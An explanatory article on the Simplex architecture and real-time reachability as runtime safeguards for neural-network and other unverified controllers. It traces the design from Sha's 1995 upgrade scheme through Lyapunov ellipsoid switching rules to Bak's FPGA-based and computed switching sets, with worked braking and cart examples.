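# The Simplex architecture and real-time reachability as safeguards for learned controllers

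## Why a controller that cannot be verified needs a safeguard

In the Simplex architecture, a controller that nobody has proved safe runs a physical machine, and a simpler, trusted controller can take over. A third component chooses between the two many times a second. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s, at first so that engineers could safely upgrade the control software of a working system. It has since become a popular form of runtime assurance, which means keeping a system safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening when needed. Much of the recent interest comes from the use of neural networks, which often control machines well but are very hard to verify. Real-time reachability is a newer technique for the same purpose. An on-board computer calculates, within a fixed fraction of a second, every state the machine could reach in the next moments, and the third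 component uses the result to choose a controller.

### A car, a wall and a neural network

A small car drives along a corridor towards a wall, and a neural network controls its throttle and brake. The car is the plant, the control engineer's term for the physical system being controlled. The plant's state is the list of numbers needed to predict its motion, in this case the distance d to the wall and the speed v. A controller is a rule that turns the state into a command. The network, which is the controller here, issues one command per control period, say every 0.05 seconds, and the command stays fixed until the next one.

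Between commands, physics moves the car. A differential equation, which gives the rate at which each part of the state changes, describes the motion:

d′ = −v,  v′ = u

The distance d between the car and the wall shrinks at a rate equal to the car's speed, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, which the motor and brakes limit to between −a and a. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model. The safety property, which is the condition that must hold at every moment, is that d stays above zero.

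An engineer could check a line in a hand-written controller that commands braking below a certain distance. A network's behaviour comes from a large number of learned weights, and typically no single weight represents a braking rule. Test drives provide only limited evidence of safety. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation puts an "extremely improbable" failure at about one in a billion flight hours, and a single vehicle would have to run continuously for more than 100,000 years to log that many. Some controllers also keep learning in the field, so the controller on the road may no longer be the one that engineers examined. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) consider this trend a poor fit for classical verification.

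### Collision-free states can be beyond saving

A safeguard must look further ahead than the next state, because the car has inertia and cannot stop at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard predicts only the next state before each command takes effect, and brakes if the car is about to touch the wall. The car travels at 4 metres per second, and full braking takes off 4 metres per second every second. The car covers 0.2 metres in one control period, so the safeguard brakes only when the wall is 0.2 metres away, and the car hits the wall at about 3.8 metres per second.

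The stopping distance at speed v is v²/(2a), here 2 metres. Once the car was closer than that, no command could prevent a collision, yet it kept passing the next-state check for almost half a second. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, named such states and defined them as those from which the system eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. Steven LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the extreme example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour two metres from a large wall. The distance within which a collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed, so the small car needs 8 metres to stop from 8 metres per second.

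For a single car moving along a line, a formula identifies the states from which a collision is unavoidable. Real vehicles can also swerve, and obstacles vary in shape. LaValle reports that no practical method accurately identifies such states for general systems.

Designers of safeguards therefore choose one fallback controller, the simple controller that takes over in an emergency, and look for its recoverable region. This is the set of states from which that controller keeps the plant safe from then on. It contains no inevitable collision states, but it can leave out states from which a different controller could still avoid a collision. For example, a fallback controller that brakes at half strength needs 4 metres to stop the car from 4 metres per second. If the car is travelling at that speed 3 metres from the wall, it is outside the recoverable region, although harder braking would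 still stop it in time.

### What a reachable set can prove

So far the arithmetic has assumed exact knowledge. In practice, the sensors might measure the car's distance from the wall as 3 metres, give or take 0.1, and its speed as 4 metres per second, give or take 0.2, while the grip of the tyres allows a braking rate anywhere between 3.5 and 4 metres per second squared. The car's reachable set is all the states it can reach within a given time from the given starting states, inputs and disturbances. Under full braking, the car in this example could stop anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3 metres short of the wall.

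When the equations are more complicated, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so software computes an over-approximation, which is a set that is certain to contain the true one and is usually larger. Suppose that in every state in the computed set, the car is clear of the wall while moving and comes to rest 0.1 to 1.6 metres short of it. Because the computed set contains every state the car can reach, this proves that the car cannot touch the wall.

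Suppose a cruder computation returns a set that extends 0.2 metres into the wall. This does not prove that the car can hit the wall, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the car can never reach, as it does in this example. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels such a result "inconclusive" rather than unsafe. A safeguard that treats every overlap as a danger will sometimes brake unnecessarily, but it will not miss a collision as long as the model of the car is correct.

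Simulation gives no such assurance, however many runs it includes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) simulated a delivery robot's fallback controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, nearly 1.2 million runs. From the starting states they then accepted as recoverable, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from its path. In later simulations, the complete system strayed 0.936 metres on a track with sharp corners, because the earlier runs had not covered the worst cases that such corners create. The 0.681 metres was therefore not a bound, although the robot stayed within its 1-metre limit.

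A reachable set also covers the plant's future only up to a horizon, so a set with a two-second horizon proves safety for only two seconds. To get a lasting guarantee, engineers show that the plant ends up in a condition it can safely maintain forever. For a car, this can be standing still. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling in a safe loiter pattern as the equivalent for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air.

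While the car brakes, its speed follows v′ = −4. If that equation still applied after the speed reached zero, the car would start to drive backwards, so the model has to switch to v′ = 0 at that moment. A hybrid automaton is a model that can switch equations in this way. It has a finite number of discrete modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for when the system jumps between modes and how the state changes when it does. Handing the car from one controller to another is also a jump between modes.

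Whether a hybrid automaton can ever reach a given set of bad states is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every automaton. Existing tools therefore often over-approximate the states reachable within a limited time, and Maderbacher and colleagues warn that the over-approximation error can accumulate as the computation continues. Further work, which began to appear in 2014, was needed to do this on board within about one control period.

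### The three parts of the Simplex architecture

The architecture places three components between the car's sensors and its motor. The advanced controller, here the neural network, is designed for speed or another goal and carries no guarantee. The fallback controller, here a simple routine, applies full braking. In each control period, both controllers receive the state and propose a command. The decision module also receives the state and sends one of the two commands to the car. The car responds, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats.

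A driving lesson works in much the same way. The learner drives while the instructor sits alongside with a second brake pedal. The instructor needs to know how the car brakes and how much road is left, but not how the learner thinks. In Simplex terms, the instructor acts as the decision module when judging whether to step in, and as the fallback controller when braking. But an instructor can improvise, whereas the decision module applies a rule fixed in advance.

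In its simplest form, the rule tests whether the network's command would leave the car inside the recoverable region one control period later. Suppose the car is again doing 4 metres per second, and the network commands full acceleration of 4 metres per second per second, the same rate at which the car can brake. One period later, the car will be 0.205 metres closer to the wall and moving at 4.2 metres per second, so it will need 2.205 metres to stop. The decision module must therefore reject the command at any distance below 2.41 metres and cannot wait until the car is 2 metres from the wall.

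The guarantee follows by induction. If the car is in the recoverable region now, either the network's command keeps it there or the fallback controller takes over and, by the definition of that region, keeps the car safe. The same reasoning applies in every later period. The argument holds regardless of what the network computes, so the network can be arbitrarily bad. In the traditional design, the other two components must be proven correct instead. The fallback controller has to behave as its designers claim, and the decision module needs a correct test for the recoverable region. In the original Simplex work, that test checked whether the state lay inside an ellipsoid.

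The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class this system as Simplex-style runtime assurance.

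### Two aims: safety and little conservatism

A decision module that always chose the fallback controller would satisfy the safety property, but the car would stand in the corridor with its brakes on. Mehmood and colleagues make this point formally, and therefore also require that a sufficiently good advanced controller keep control. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) say that the system must never enter an unsafe state and should use the advanced controller as much as possible. Overriding the advanced controller when safety does not require it is usually called conservatism.

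An overly cautious safeguard can cancel the whole benefit of a learned controller. On a square track in simulation, the fully trained network of Jäger and colleagues averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed as far as 1.375 metres from the path, beyond the 1-metre limit. Inside a Simplex architecture, the worst deviation fell to 0.708 metres, but the average speed fell to 0.492 metres per second. The fallback controller alone averaged 0.490 metres per second and strayed at most 0.539 metres, so the robot would have done at least as well without the network. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to a cautious estimate of the recoverable region and a rule that kept the fallback controller in charge for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. On a gently curving track, the network needed little intervention, and the combined system kept nearly all of the network's speed.

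Needless overrides can also reduce safety, because people switch off systems that annoy them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16 system. Its developers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

Designers can serve both aims by proving a larger recoverable region. If they show that the fallback controller can recover from 2.5 metres, where they previously had to assume 4, the network can drive for longer under the same guarantee.

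### Guarding the controller or proving it safe

Runtime assurance guards an unverified network while it operates. The alternative is to prove a property of the network, or of the network and the plant together, before deployment. For the car, this could mean computing an over-approximation of all the states it can reach under the network's control, from every permitted starting state, and showing that none of them touches the wall. Some methods do this by passing whole sets of inputs, represented as star sets, through the network at once. If the proof succeeds, the car doesn't need a fallback controller or a decision module to guarantee that property.

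Hobbs and colleagues give the main argument for guarding a controller instead of verifying it. The safeguard does not get harder to verify as the advanced controller gets more complex, and engineers need not verify it again each time they change that controller. An offline proof about a network does not cover the different network that retraining produces. But guarding requires a working fallback controller and enough onboard computing power to decide in time whether to switch to it, and a network that is often overridden may be of little use, as with the delivery robot. Hobbs and colleagues also do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the advanced controller.

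Both approaches depend on an accurate model of the plant. If the corridor floor is wet and the tyres brake half as hard as the equations assume, the car needs 4 metres to stop instead of the calculated 2, and neither guarantee applies.

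## The original Simplex design, 1995 to 2001

### Upgrading a factory without stopping it

Lui Sha and two colleagues, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with funding from the US Department of Defense. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), they observe that many factories and defence systems kept outdated computers because nobody had a good way to limit the risk of an upgrade.

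They give two anecdotes from industry. A research department found a way to raise a product's yield and quality, and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. Using it in the factory required only minor changes to several hundred lines of control code, but the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager talked management out of the improvement. Another factory had controllers from five vendors when an old machine failed, and the best replacement came from a sixth. Connecting the new machine to the rest cost several times its purchase price.

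Engineers usually protected critical systems by running identical software on several computers and acting on the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not a software bug, because every copy has the same bug. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

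Escaping the paradox requires letting the new software behave differently from the old. Sha and colleagues therefore relied on analytic redundancy, in which two components may give different outputs as long as both satisfy a given set of requirements. Their example is an airliner's oxygen mask, which is a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but still delivers enough oxygen to keep passengers alive. For a controller, the requirements concern the plant. Safety specifications exclude "mishap states", which involve damage or injury, and performance specifications cover properties such as how quickly the plant responds. A monitor can then judge a new controller by its effect on the plant, without comparing its commands with the old controller's.

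### The 1995 design

The basic building block was the replacement unit, one or more running programs that engineers could exchange for another unit while the system kept working. An exchange took four steps:

1. The system starts the new unit alongside the old one.
2. The new unit receives live data and computes commands, which the system monitors but does not use.
3. The system waits until the new unit's output has settled.
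4. The system turns the old unit's output off and the new unit's output on.

If the switch failed during a joint replacement of several units, the system could return to the old ones automatically.

A unit can pass all four steps and still contain a bug that shows up later. Where a failure could do damage, the designers therefore added a safety unit, which ran a trusted controller. The new software could communicate with the rest of the system only through this unit, so the safety unit could cut it off. In some designs, this included communication with the sensors and motors. The fallback controller originated in this safety unit, which in 1995 was an optional part of a larger scheme for managing upgrades.

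The designers also had to stop faulty software from disabling the safety units. Each subsystem normally ran in its own region of memory, so that a programming error in one could not overwrite another's memory. A program stuck in a loop could still use up the processor's time. To guard against this, the system could either count the processor cycles that each program used or give the safety units higher priority. A scheduling theorem let engineers check in advance that every task would meet its deadline.

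For plants that also needed protection from hardware failure, Sha and colleagues replaced majority voting with a leadership scheme for three computers. One computer, the leader, controls the plant while the other two monitor whether the plant still meets its requirements. If the majority finds a violation, the group replaces the leader within twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable. A single upgraded computer can improve the plant's behaviour as leader because it does not have to agree with the other two.

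Two prototypes demonstrated the design. In the first, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Members of the audience rewrote the control software while it ran and inserted whatever bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. The second prototype used three computers and withstood even malicious attacks by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. Neither demonstration was a measured trial, and the 1995 report gives no count of the bugs tried. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to an industrial process, plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which is standard in semiconductor manufacturing.

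### Why several versions may be worse than one

By 2001 Sha had moved to the University of Illinois and turned the design into a general argument about reliable software. Many engineers believed that diversity makes software robust because three teams writing the same program independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned this belief by considering how much development effort the extra versions require.

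The argument starts from three postulates, which Foo sets out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the paper. Complexity breeds bugs. Bugs are not equal, because a team fixes the obvious ones quickly and then needs more and more effort for each of the rest. And budgets are finite, so every additional version takes effort away from the others. A simple formula satisfies the first two:

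R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that the program runs for a time t without failing. C is the program's logical complexity, roughly the number of cases somebody would have to check to verify it, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity has the same effect on R as halving the effort.

Suppose that one team with the whole budget would write a program with a reliability of 0.90. If three teams share the budget equally, each has a third of the effort, so the exponent triples and each version has a reliability of 0.90³, or about 0.73. A majority vote works if at least two of the three versions work. The probability of this is 3 × 0.73² − 2 × 0.73³, or about 0.82, which is lower than the single program's 0.90.

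According to Foo, the single version is more reliable "nearly all the time". In this formula, however, three versions with voting are more reliable once the single program's reliability would exceed about 96 per cent, and safety-critical software has to be far better than that. If the single program's reliability is 0.99, the vote reaches about 0.997. But this calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and Foo notes that no method can assure this. Teams that work from the same flawed specification may all build in the same flaw. The formula is also only a convenient curve that fits the postulates, not something that Sha measured. It shows that diversity has a drawback, but it cannot settle whether diversity is worthwhile in a given project.

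Using diverse versions improves reliability much more when the system can check their results. In a scheme called recovery blocks, the system runs one version, tests its answer and moves on to the next version if the answer fails. With a perfect test, the system fails only if all three versions fail. Three versions with a reliability of 0.73 each then give about 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the single program. Perfect tests are rare, and the advantage shrinks as the test gets worse.

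Sha proposed making the versions unequal. Most programs have a few critical requirements and a longer list of desirable ones. A component that meets only the critical requirements can be much simpler, and in the formula lower complexity raises reliability as much as greater effort does. If the simple component has a tenth of the complexity and receives half the budget, its reliability is about 0.98. The critical requirements are then met more reliably than with the single program, even if the complex component never works. Simplicity also makes a formal proof more feasible, and a proof gives stronger assurance than any figure from this formula.

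### Sorting a list with a program nobody trusts

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. The critical requirement is that the list ends up in the right order, and the desirable one is speed. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is easy to verify but slow. It can take about 500,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Quicksort typically needs about 10,000 but is harder to get right. In Foo's account, engineers have verified bubble sort but not quicksort, so they run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort. If quicksort sorted the list correctly, bubble sort makes one pass without swapping anything and stops. Otherwise, bubble sort finishes the sorting.

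This works only if quicksort cannot damage the list. If it lost an item, the remaining items could still be in order, and bubble sort would not detect the loss. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper by Sha, describes the necessary protection. Quicksort runs in its own virtual machine and can access the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete them. The same object checks that the result is in order, which takes 999 comparisons for 1,000 items. If quicksort fails this check or a timer expires before it finishes, bubble sort sorts the list.

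The combined system sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that the fast program could even be a person. The verified part also guarantees a minimum speed, which engineers can raise by verifying a faster algorithm. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) treats Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms, so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

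It is easy to check whether a list is sorted, but there may be no way to tell whether a command to a motor is correct. Sha's decision module can therefore let a doubtful command through as long as it leaves the plant in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex new controller for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses control laws Boeing originally developed for the 747. Under this principle, the new controller should fly the aircraft only within the range of conditions that the old one can handle.

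Foo's summary of the 2001 paper already lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify technologies that could serve as the advanced controller. A system that uses one must give its decision module a precise description of the recoverable region.

### An ellipsoid as the switching rule

Engineers first describe the plant's limits, such as a maximum speed or motor current. Each limit is a flat boundary in the space of possible states, and together the limits enclose a many-sided region of admissible states. Engineers then look for a smaller region inside it that the plant never leaves once the fallback controller takes over.

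For linear plants, engineers can compute such a region. The 2014 slide deck *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid* credits the method to a 1999 case study of the inverted pendulum by Danbing Seto and Sha. A linear plant obeys

**x**′ = A**x** + B**u**

Here **x** is the state, written as a column of numbers and measured from the set-point, the state in which the plant should settle. **x**′ is its rate of change, and **u** is the command. The matrix A describes how the plant moves without any command, and B describes how the command affects it. The fallback controller uses the rule **u** = K**x**, where K is a matrix of gains, so each command is a weighted sum of the state's components.

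The method looks for a matrix P that turns the state into a single number,

V = **x**ᵀP**x**

where **x**ᵀ is the same list of numbers written as a row. P has to be positive definite, which means that V is zero at the set-point and positive everywhere else. V then resembles the height of a bowl with the set-point at the bottom, and all states at the same height form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if the state has more than two components. Two conditions make the bowl useful:

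- Under the fallback controller, V decreases from every state except the set-point.
- Every state with V below 1 respects all the limits.

Under the fallback controller, V always decreases until the plant reaches the set-point, so a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid V < 1 stays inside it and never breaks a limit. V is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician who introduced the technique.

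The first condition requires the matrix (A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) to be negative definite, the opposite of positive definite. If K is given, this condition is linear in the unknown entries of P, which is why it is called a linear matrix inequality. If the software must choose K as well, the condition contains products of unknowns, but changing variables to P⁻¹ and KP⁻¹ makes it linear again. Standard optimisation software can then find the controller and the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), engineers have used the method for Simplex systems as complicated as automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16.

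Engineers do all the hard computation in advance. On board, the decision module only computes **x**ᵀP**x** and compares the result with 1, which even 1990s computers could do thousands of times a second.

### A worked example

A cart runs along a track, and the fallback controller has to bring it to rest at the middle. Its state consists of the position x in metres and the velocity v in metres per second. The command is the acceleration u, and the fallback controller uses

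u = −x − 2v

It pushes the cart towards the middle and damps its motion. The track ends 1 metre from the middle on either side, and the motor can accelerate the cart by at most 1 metre per second squared, so |x| and |u| must both stay at or below 1.

Take the matrix P with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Multiplied out, it gives

V = 1.5x² + xv + 0.5v²

Position changes at the rate v and velocity at the rate u. With the controller's formula for u, the rate of change of V is −x² − v², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the middle, so the first condition holds.

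The limits determine how large the ellipse can be. For this controller,

9V = u² + 0.5(5x + v)²

as anyone can check by multiplying out. The last term is never negative, so u² is at most 9V, and the motor stays within its limit wherever V is at most 1/9. No larger value will do, because at x = 1/9 and v = −5/9 the last term vanishes and the controller asks for exactly 1. The track imposes no further restriction, since the cart is never more than a third of a metre from the middle inside this ellipse. The switching rule is therefore

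1.5x² + xv + 0.5v² ≤ 1/9

Multiplying P by nine would put the rule into the standard form with 1 on the right.

If the cart is at rest 0.25 metres from the middle, V is 0.094. This is below 1/9, or about 0.111, so the advanced controller may keep control. At rest 0.3 metres from the middle, V is 0.135, and the decision module switches to the fallback controller. This switch is unnecessary, because the fallback controller would bring the cart straight back from there without commanding an acceleration above 0.3 metres per second squared. It could recover from rest anywhere on the track, but the rule requires a switch whenever the cart is at rest more than 0.27 metres from the middle.

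Part of this conservatism comes from the choice of P. The largest ellipse for the same controller and limits is x² + u² ≤ 1, or 2x² + 4xv + 4v² ≤ 1 in position and velocity. It has about three times the area and accepts a cart at rest up to 0.71 metres from the middle. The rest comes from using an ellipse at all, since no ellipse fits the true recoverable region exactly. From 2014, researchers enlarged the usable region by computing reachable sets on board.

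Real plants are rarely linear, so engineers usually approximate them with a linear model near the set-point. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes fixed ellipsoids as quick to check but conservative for nonlinear systems. The rule also assumes that the limits never change. *Online Fault Tolerance Strategy for Abrupt Reachability Constraint Changes* (2025) notes that engineers conventionally fix the forbidden regions at the design stage, so an obstacle that appears on the cart's track would make the ellipse invalid. Some plants, such as chemical processes, may not have a precise model, and Foo mentions that engineers might then have to find the region by experiment.

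### The margin for one control period

The ellipse guarantees safety only from the moment the fallback controller takes over. If the decision module approves the advanced controller, that controller's command acts on the plant for a whole control period before the next check. Suppose the period is 0.1 seconds, the cart is at rest at 0.25 metres, and the advanced controller commands full acceleration away from the middle. The state passes the test, but one period later the cart is at 0.255 metres and moving outwards at 0.1 metres per second. V is then 0.128, so the cart has left the ellipse. The guarantee no longer applies, although in this case the fallback controller would still recover the cart.

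*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy. Engineers calculate the state's maximum rate of change, multiply it by the length of the period and shrink the region by the result. For the cart, no permitted command can raise V by more than about 0.71 per second anywhere in the ellipse, or 0.071 per period. The decision module must therefore switch as soon as V exceeds 0.111 − 0.071, or 0.040. A cart at rest now passes only within 0.16 metres of the middle, down from 0.27. With a period of 0.01 seconds, the limit would be 0.26 metres, so a faster computer makes the test less conservative.

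The margin allows for the worst command the advanced controller could give. The decision module can avoid most of this loss by predicting where the proposed command would take the plant and testing that state rather than the current one. At 0.25 metres, it would then reject full acceleration outwards but allow the advanced controller to coast or push inwards. This requires a trustworthy prediction in every period.

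Designers also need a rule for handing control back. If the advanced controller regained control as soon as the plant re-entered the region, it could push the plant straight out again, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system that guards a deep-learning controller with the same kind of ellipsoid. To avoid rapid switching, the system hands control back only after the fallback controller has brought the plant close to its resting state, within a threshold of 0.1 that was chosen empirically.

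The fallback controller can protect the plant only if its program is running when it has to take over. In the single-computer version of 1995, the advanced and fallback controllers shared a processor and an operating system. Separate memory and higher priority protected the fallback controller from bugs in the control software, but a crash of the operating system would have stopped both controllers.

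## Stanley Bak's thesis work, 2009 to 2013: isolated hardware and computed switching rules

### Moving the fallback controller to its own chip

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out that the microprocessor and the middleware that carries data between programs can fail beneath a verified fallback controller, as can the operating system. Stanley Bak, the first author, was a graduate student at the University of Illinois, and Sha was a co-author.

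The System-Level Simplex Architecture divides the work between two pieces of hardware. The advanced controller stays on the microprocessor with its operating system. The fallback controller and the decision module move to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. These circuits can carry out the control rule directly, without an operating system that could crash.

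For the separation to work, the sensors must be wired directly to the FPGA, because a faulty processor could otherwise delay or falsify the measurements, and the motor must take commands only from the FPGA. With this wiring, the fallback controller can take over if the processor hangs and sends no new command.

Circuits can contain design errors too, so Bak and his co-authors automated much of the design process. Their tools build and check a description of the whole system in AADL, a language for specifying how hardware and software fit together. The tools then generate the circuit design in VHDL, a language for describing hardware.

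To test the architecture, Bak and colleagues introduced faults into a system that balanced an inverted pendulum. The system withstood faults in the control software and the operating system. The design should also let it survive a microprocessor failure, but the results they highlight concern software. They also designed a cardiac pacemaker on the same principle and compared its safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device. The comparison did not involve patients.

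This protection requires an extra chip. Some later designs use only one computer. One restarts the whole computer after a fault, and engineers verify in advance that the plant will stay safe during the restart. Another uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated parts.

### Protection against an attacker

The separate chip also protects the plant from malicious software. The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed industrial controllers that set motor speeds. In one sequence it drove a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, although the normal range was 807 to 1,210. The operators' screens showed nothing unusual. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) treat an infected controller as another untrusted advanced controller. Their design keeps the plant safe even if the attacker has full administrator rights on the main computer, as long as the attacker cannot alter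 the FPGA.

A decision module that monitors only the plant's state does not detect an attack until the plant nears danger. Mohan and colleagues therefore had the FPGA also measure how long the control program took to run. Industrial control programs tend to be simple and repeat the same work at fixed intervals, so their running time varies little, and a change can reveal injected code. On a test pendulum, the system detected changes as small as 0.6 microseconds and could hand control to the fallback controller long before the pendulum began to tip. An attack that left the timing unchanged would escape this check, but the ordinary test of the plant's state would still apply.

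### A switching rule for machines with several modes

Even when the decision module runs on its own chip, its reliability depends on its switching rule. The ellipsoid test of the 1990s suits a plant that obeys one set of linear equations, but many machines are hybrid systems, whose equations change when they switch modes, for example when a vehicle shifts gear.

In his master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak (2009) used model checking, in which software exhaustively searches a finite model for a path to a forbidden condition. It helped him create and verify the decision logic for an industrial case study with John Deere, the maker of farm machinery, and he then generated verified circuit code from the result. In *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions*, Bak, Greer and Mitra (2010) applied the approach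 to an off-road vehicle and verified that its decision module was correct and timely.

A vehicle has infinitely many possible states, so the search needs a discrete abstraction, which is a finite model of the vehicle. A common method is to divide the states into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first can move into the second. Every motion of the vehicle then follows a path of arrows. If no path from a given cell leads to an unsafe cell, the vehicle cannot reach an unsafe state from any state in that cell.

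However, a path of arrows may not match any real motion. One state in a cell may lead left and another down, but the finite model does not distinguish between them. The search can therefore report dangers that do not exist, which makes the switching rule conservative but not unsafe.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The rule itself does not depend on how engineers carry out the search. It starts from the unsafe set, for example all states in which the vehicle touches an obstacle, and uses two sets that engineers compute backwards in time:

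- R contains every state from which the plant can still end up in the unsafe set although the fallback controller is in charge. The states outside R form the recoverable region.
- G contains every state from which the advanced controller can bring the plant into R within one control period, δ. It includes R itself.

At the start of each period, the decision module checks whether the state lies in G. If it does, the fallback controller acts for that period. Otherwise, the advanced controller may act.

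Safety follows by the same induction as in the basic Simplex design, provided that the plant starts outside R. If the plant is outside both R and G, the advanced controller cannot bring it into R before the next check. If the plant is in G but outside R, the fallback controller takes over. The plant then cannot enter R, because any state from which it could enter R under the fallback controller is itself in R.

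For a hybrid system, the backward computation has to follow jumps between modes as well as continuous motion. If a gear change can take the vehicle into R, the state just before the change belongs to R or G, depending on which controller is active.

Engineers can rarely compute either set exactly. They can safely use a larger set, but a smaller one does not guarantee safety. Any state outside an over-approximation of G is also outside the true G, so the advanced controller still cannot drive the plant into R within a period. In the extra states, the fallback controller takes over earlier than necessary but can still keep the plant safe. Over-approximating R is also safe, because computing G from a larger R gives a larger G.

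The same reasoning applies to the unknown advanced controller. To compute G exactly, engineers would have to know what that controller does in every state, which they cannot verify. They can instead assume that it may issue any command the actuators (the motors, brakes and other devices that act on the plant) allow. This assumption covers whatever the real controller does, so the resulting set contains the true G. Engineers can compute this set before anyone has written the advanced controller.

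### Why the switch comes at 12.05 metres

The example of a vehicle moving along a line shows how restrictive this assumption is. The vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and there is an obstacle in its path. The fallback controller brakes fully. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so at that speed R contains every state within 10 metres of the obstacle.

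With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the advanced controller can at worst accelerate fully until the next check. If we ignore any limit on its top speed, the vehicle covers 1.025 metres in that time and reaches 10.5 metres per second. It then needs 11.025 metres to stop. The decision module must therefore switch at 1.025 + 11.025 = 12.05 metres.

For any speed v and maximum acceleration a, the switching distance is

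D = v²/(2a) + 2vδ + aδ²

The first term is the stopping distance, and the other two account for the unknown behaviour during one period. At 10 metres per second, those two add 2.05 metres. With a period of 0.01 seconds, they would add only 0.2 metres.

Switching at 11 metres to save distance would not prevent a collision. A vehicle just over 11 metres from the obstacle would pass the check and accelerate for 0.1 seconds. It would then be about 10 metres away but need 11.025 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 3.2 metres per second.

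Like the margin around the ellipse, the rule is based on the worst possible command, whatever the advanced controller proposes. The vehicle could safely wait until 11 metres to switch if that controller commanded coasting for the next period, and until 10 metres if it was already braking fully.

The override can be brief. After one period of braking from 12.05 metres, the vehicle is 11.075 metres away and moving at 9.5 metres per second. The switching distance at that speed is 10.975 metres, so the state has already left G and the advanced controller may take over again. The safety argument still holds when the controllers alternate this quickly.

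### Generating the safeguard automatically

Few plants have a formula for the stopping distance, so the 2011 paper *Sandboxing controllers for cyber physical systems* presents a method that computes the sets automatically. A sandbox is a verified wrapper that surrounds an unverified controller and can take control of the plant before it violates a safety property. Finding R requires computing reachability over unbounded time, while finding G requires computing it over only one control period.

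The method assumes known bounds on how fast each state variable changes. These bounds limit how far the plant can move in a given time, even when nobody can solve its equations. The computation starts with the set of unsafe states, adds the states from which the plant could move into the set, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new. The final set is called a fixpoint. No state outside this set can lead into it, as the safety argument requires.

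The vehicle on a line can illustrate the idea, with its speeds divided into bands 1 metre per second wide. Full braking takes the vehicle through each band in 0.2 seconds, and within a band it never moves faster than the band's upper limit. A vehicle slower than 1 metre per second therefore covers at most 0.2 metres before it stops, so it can hit the obstacle only from within that distance. A vehicle moving at between 1 and 2 metres per second covers at most 0.4 metres before it drops into the slower band, which gives a total limit of 0.6 metres. After ten rounds, the loop reaches 10 metres per second and computes a stopping distance of 11 metres for that speed. It ends after processing the fastest band the vehicle can reach.

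The true distance is 10 metres, and the error comes from treating the vehicle as if it always moved at the top speed of its band. Narrower bands reduce the error. Bands of 0.5 metres per second give 10.5 metres after 20 rounds, and bands of 0.1 give 10.1 metres after 100. All three answers are safe because each overstates the distance. With the sandboxing method, engineers can similarly get a more accurate set by using more computing time.

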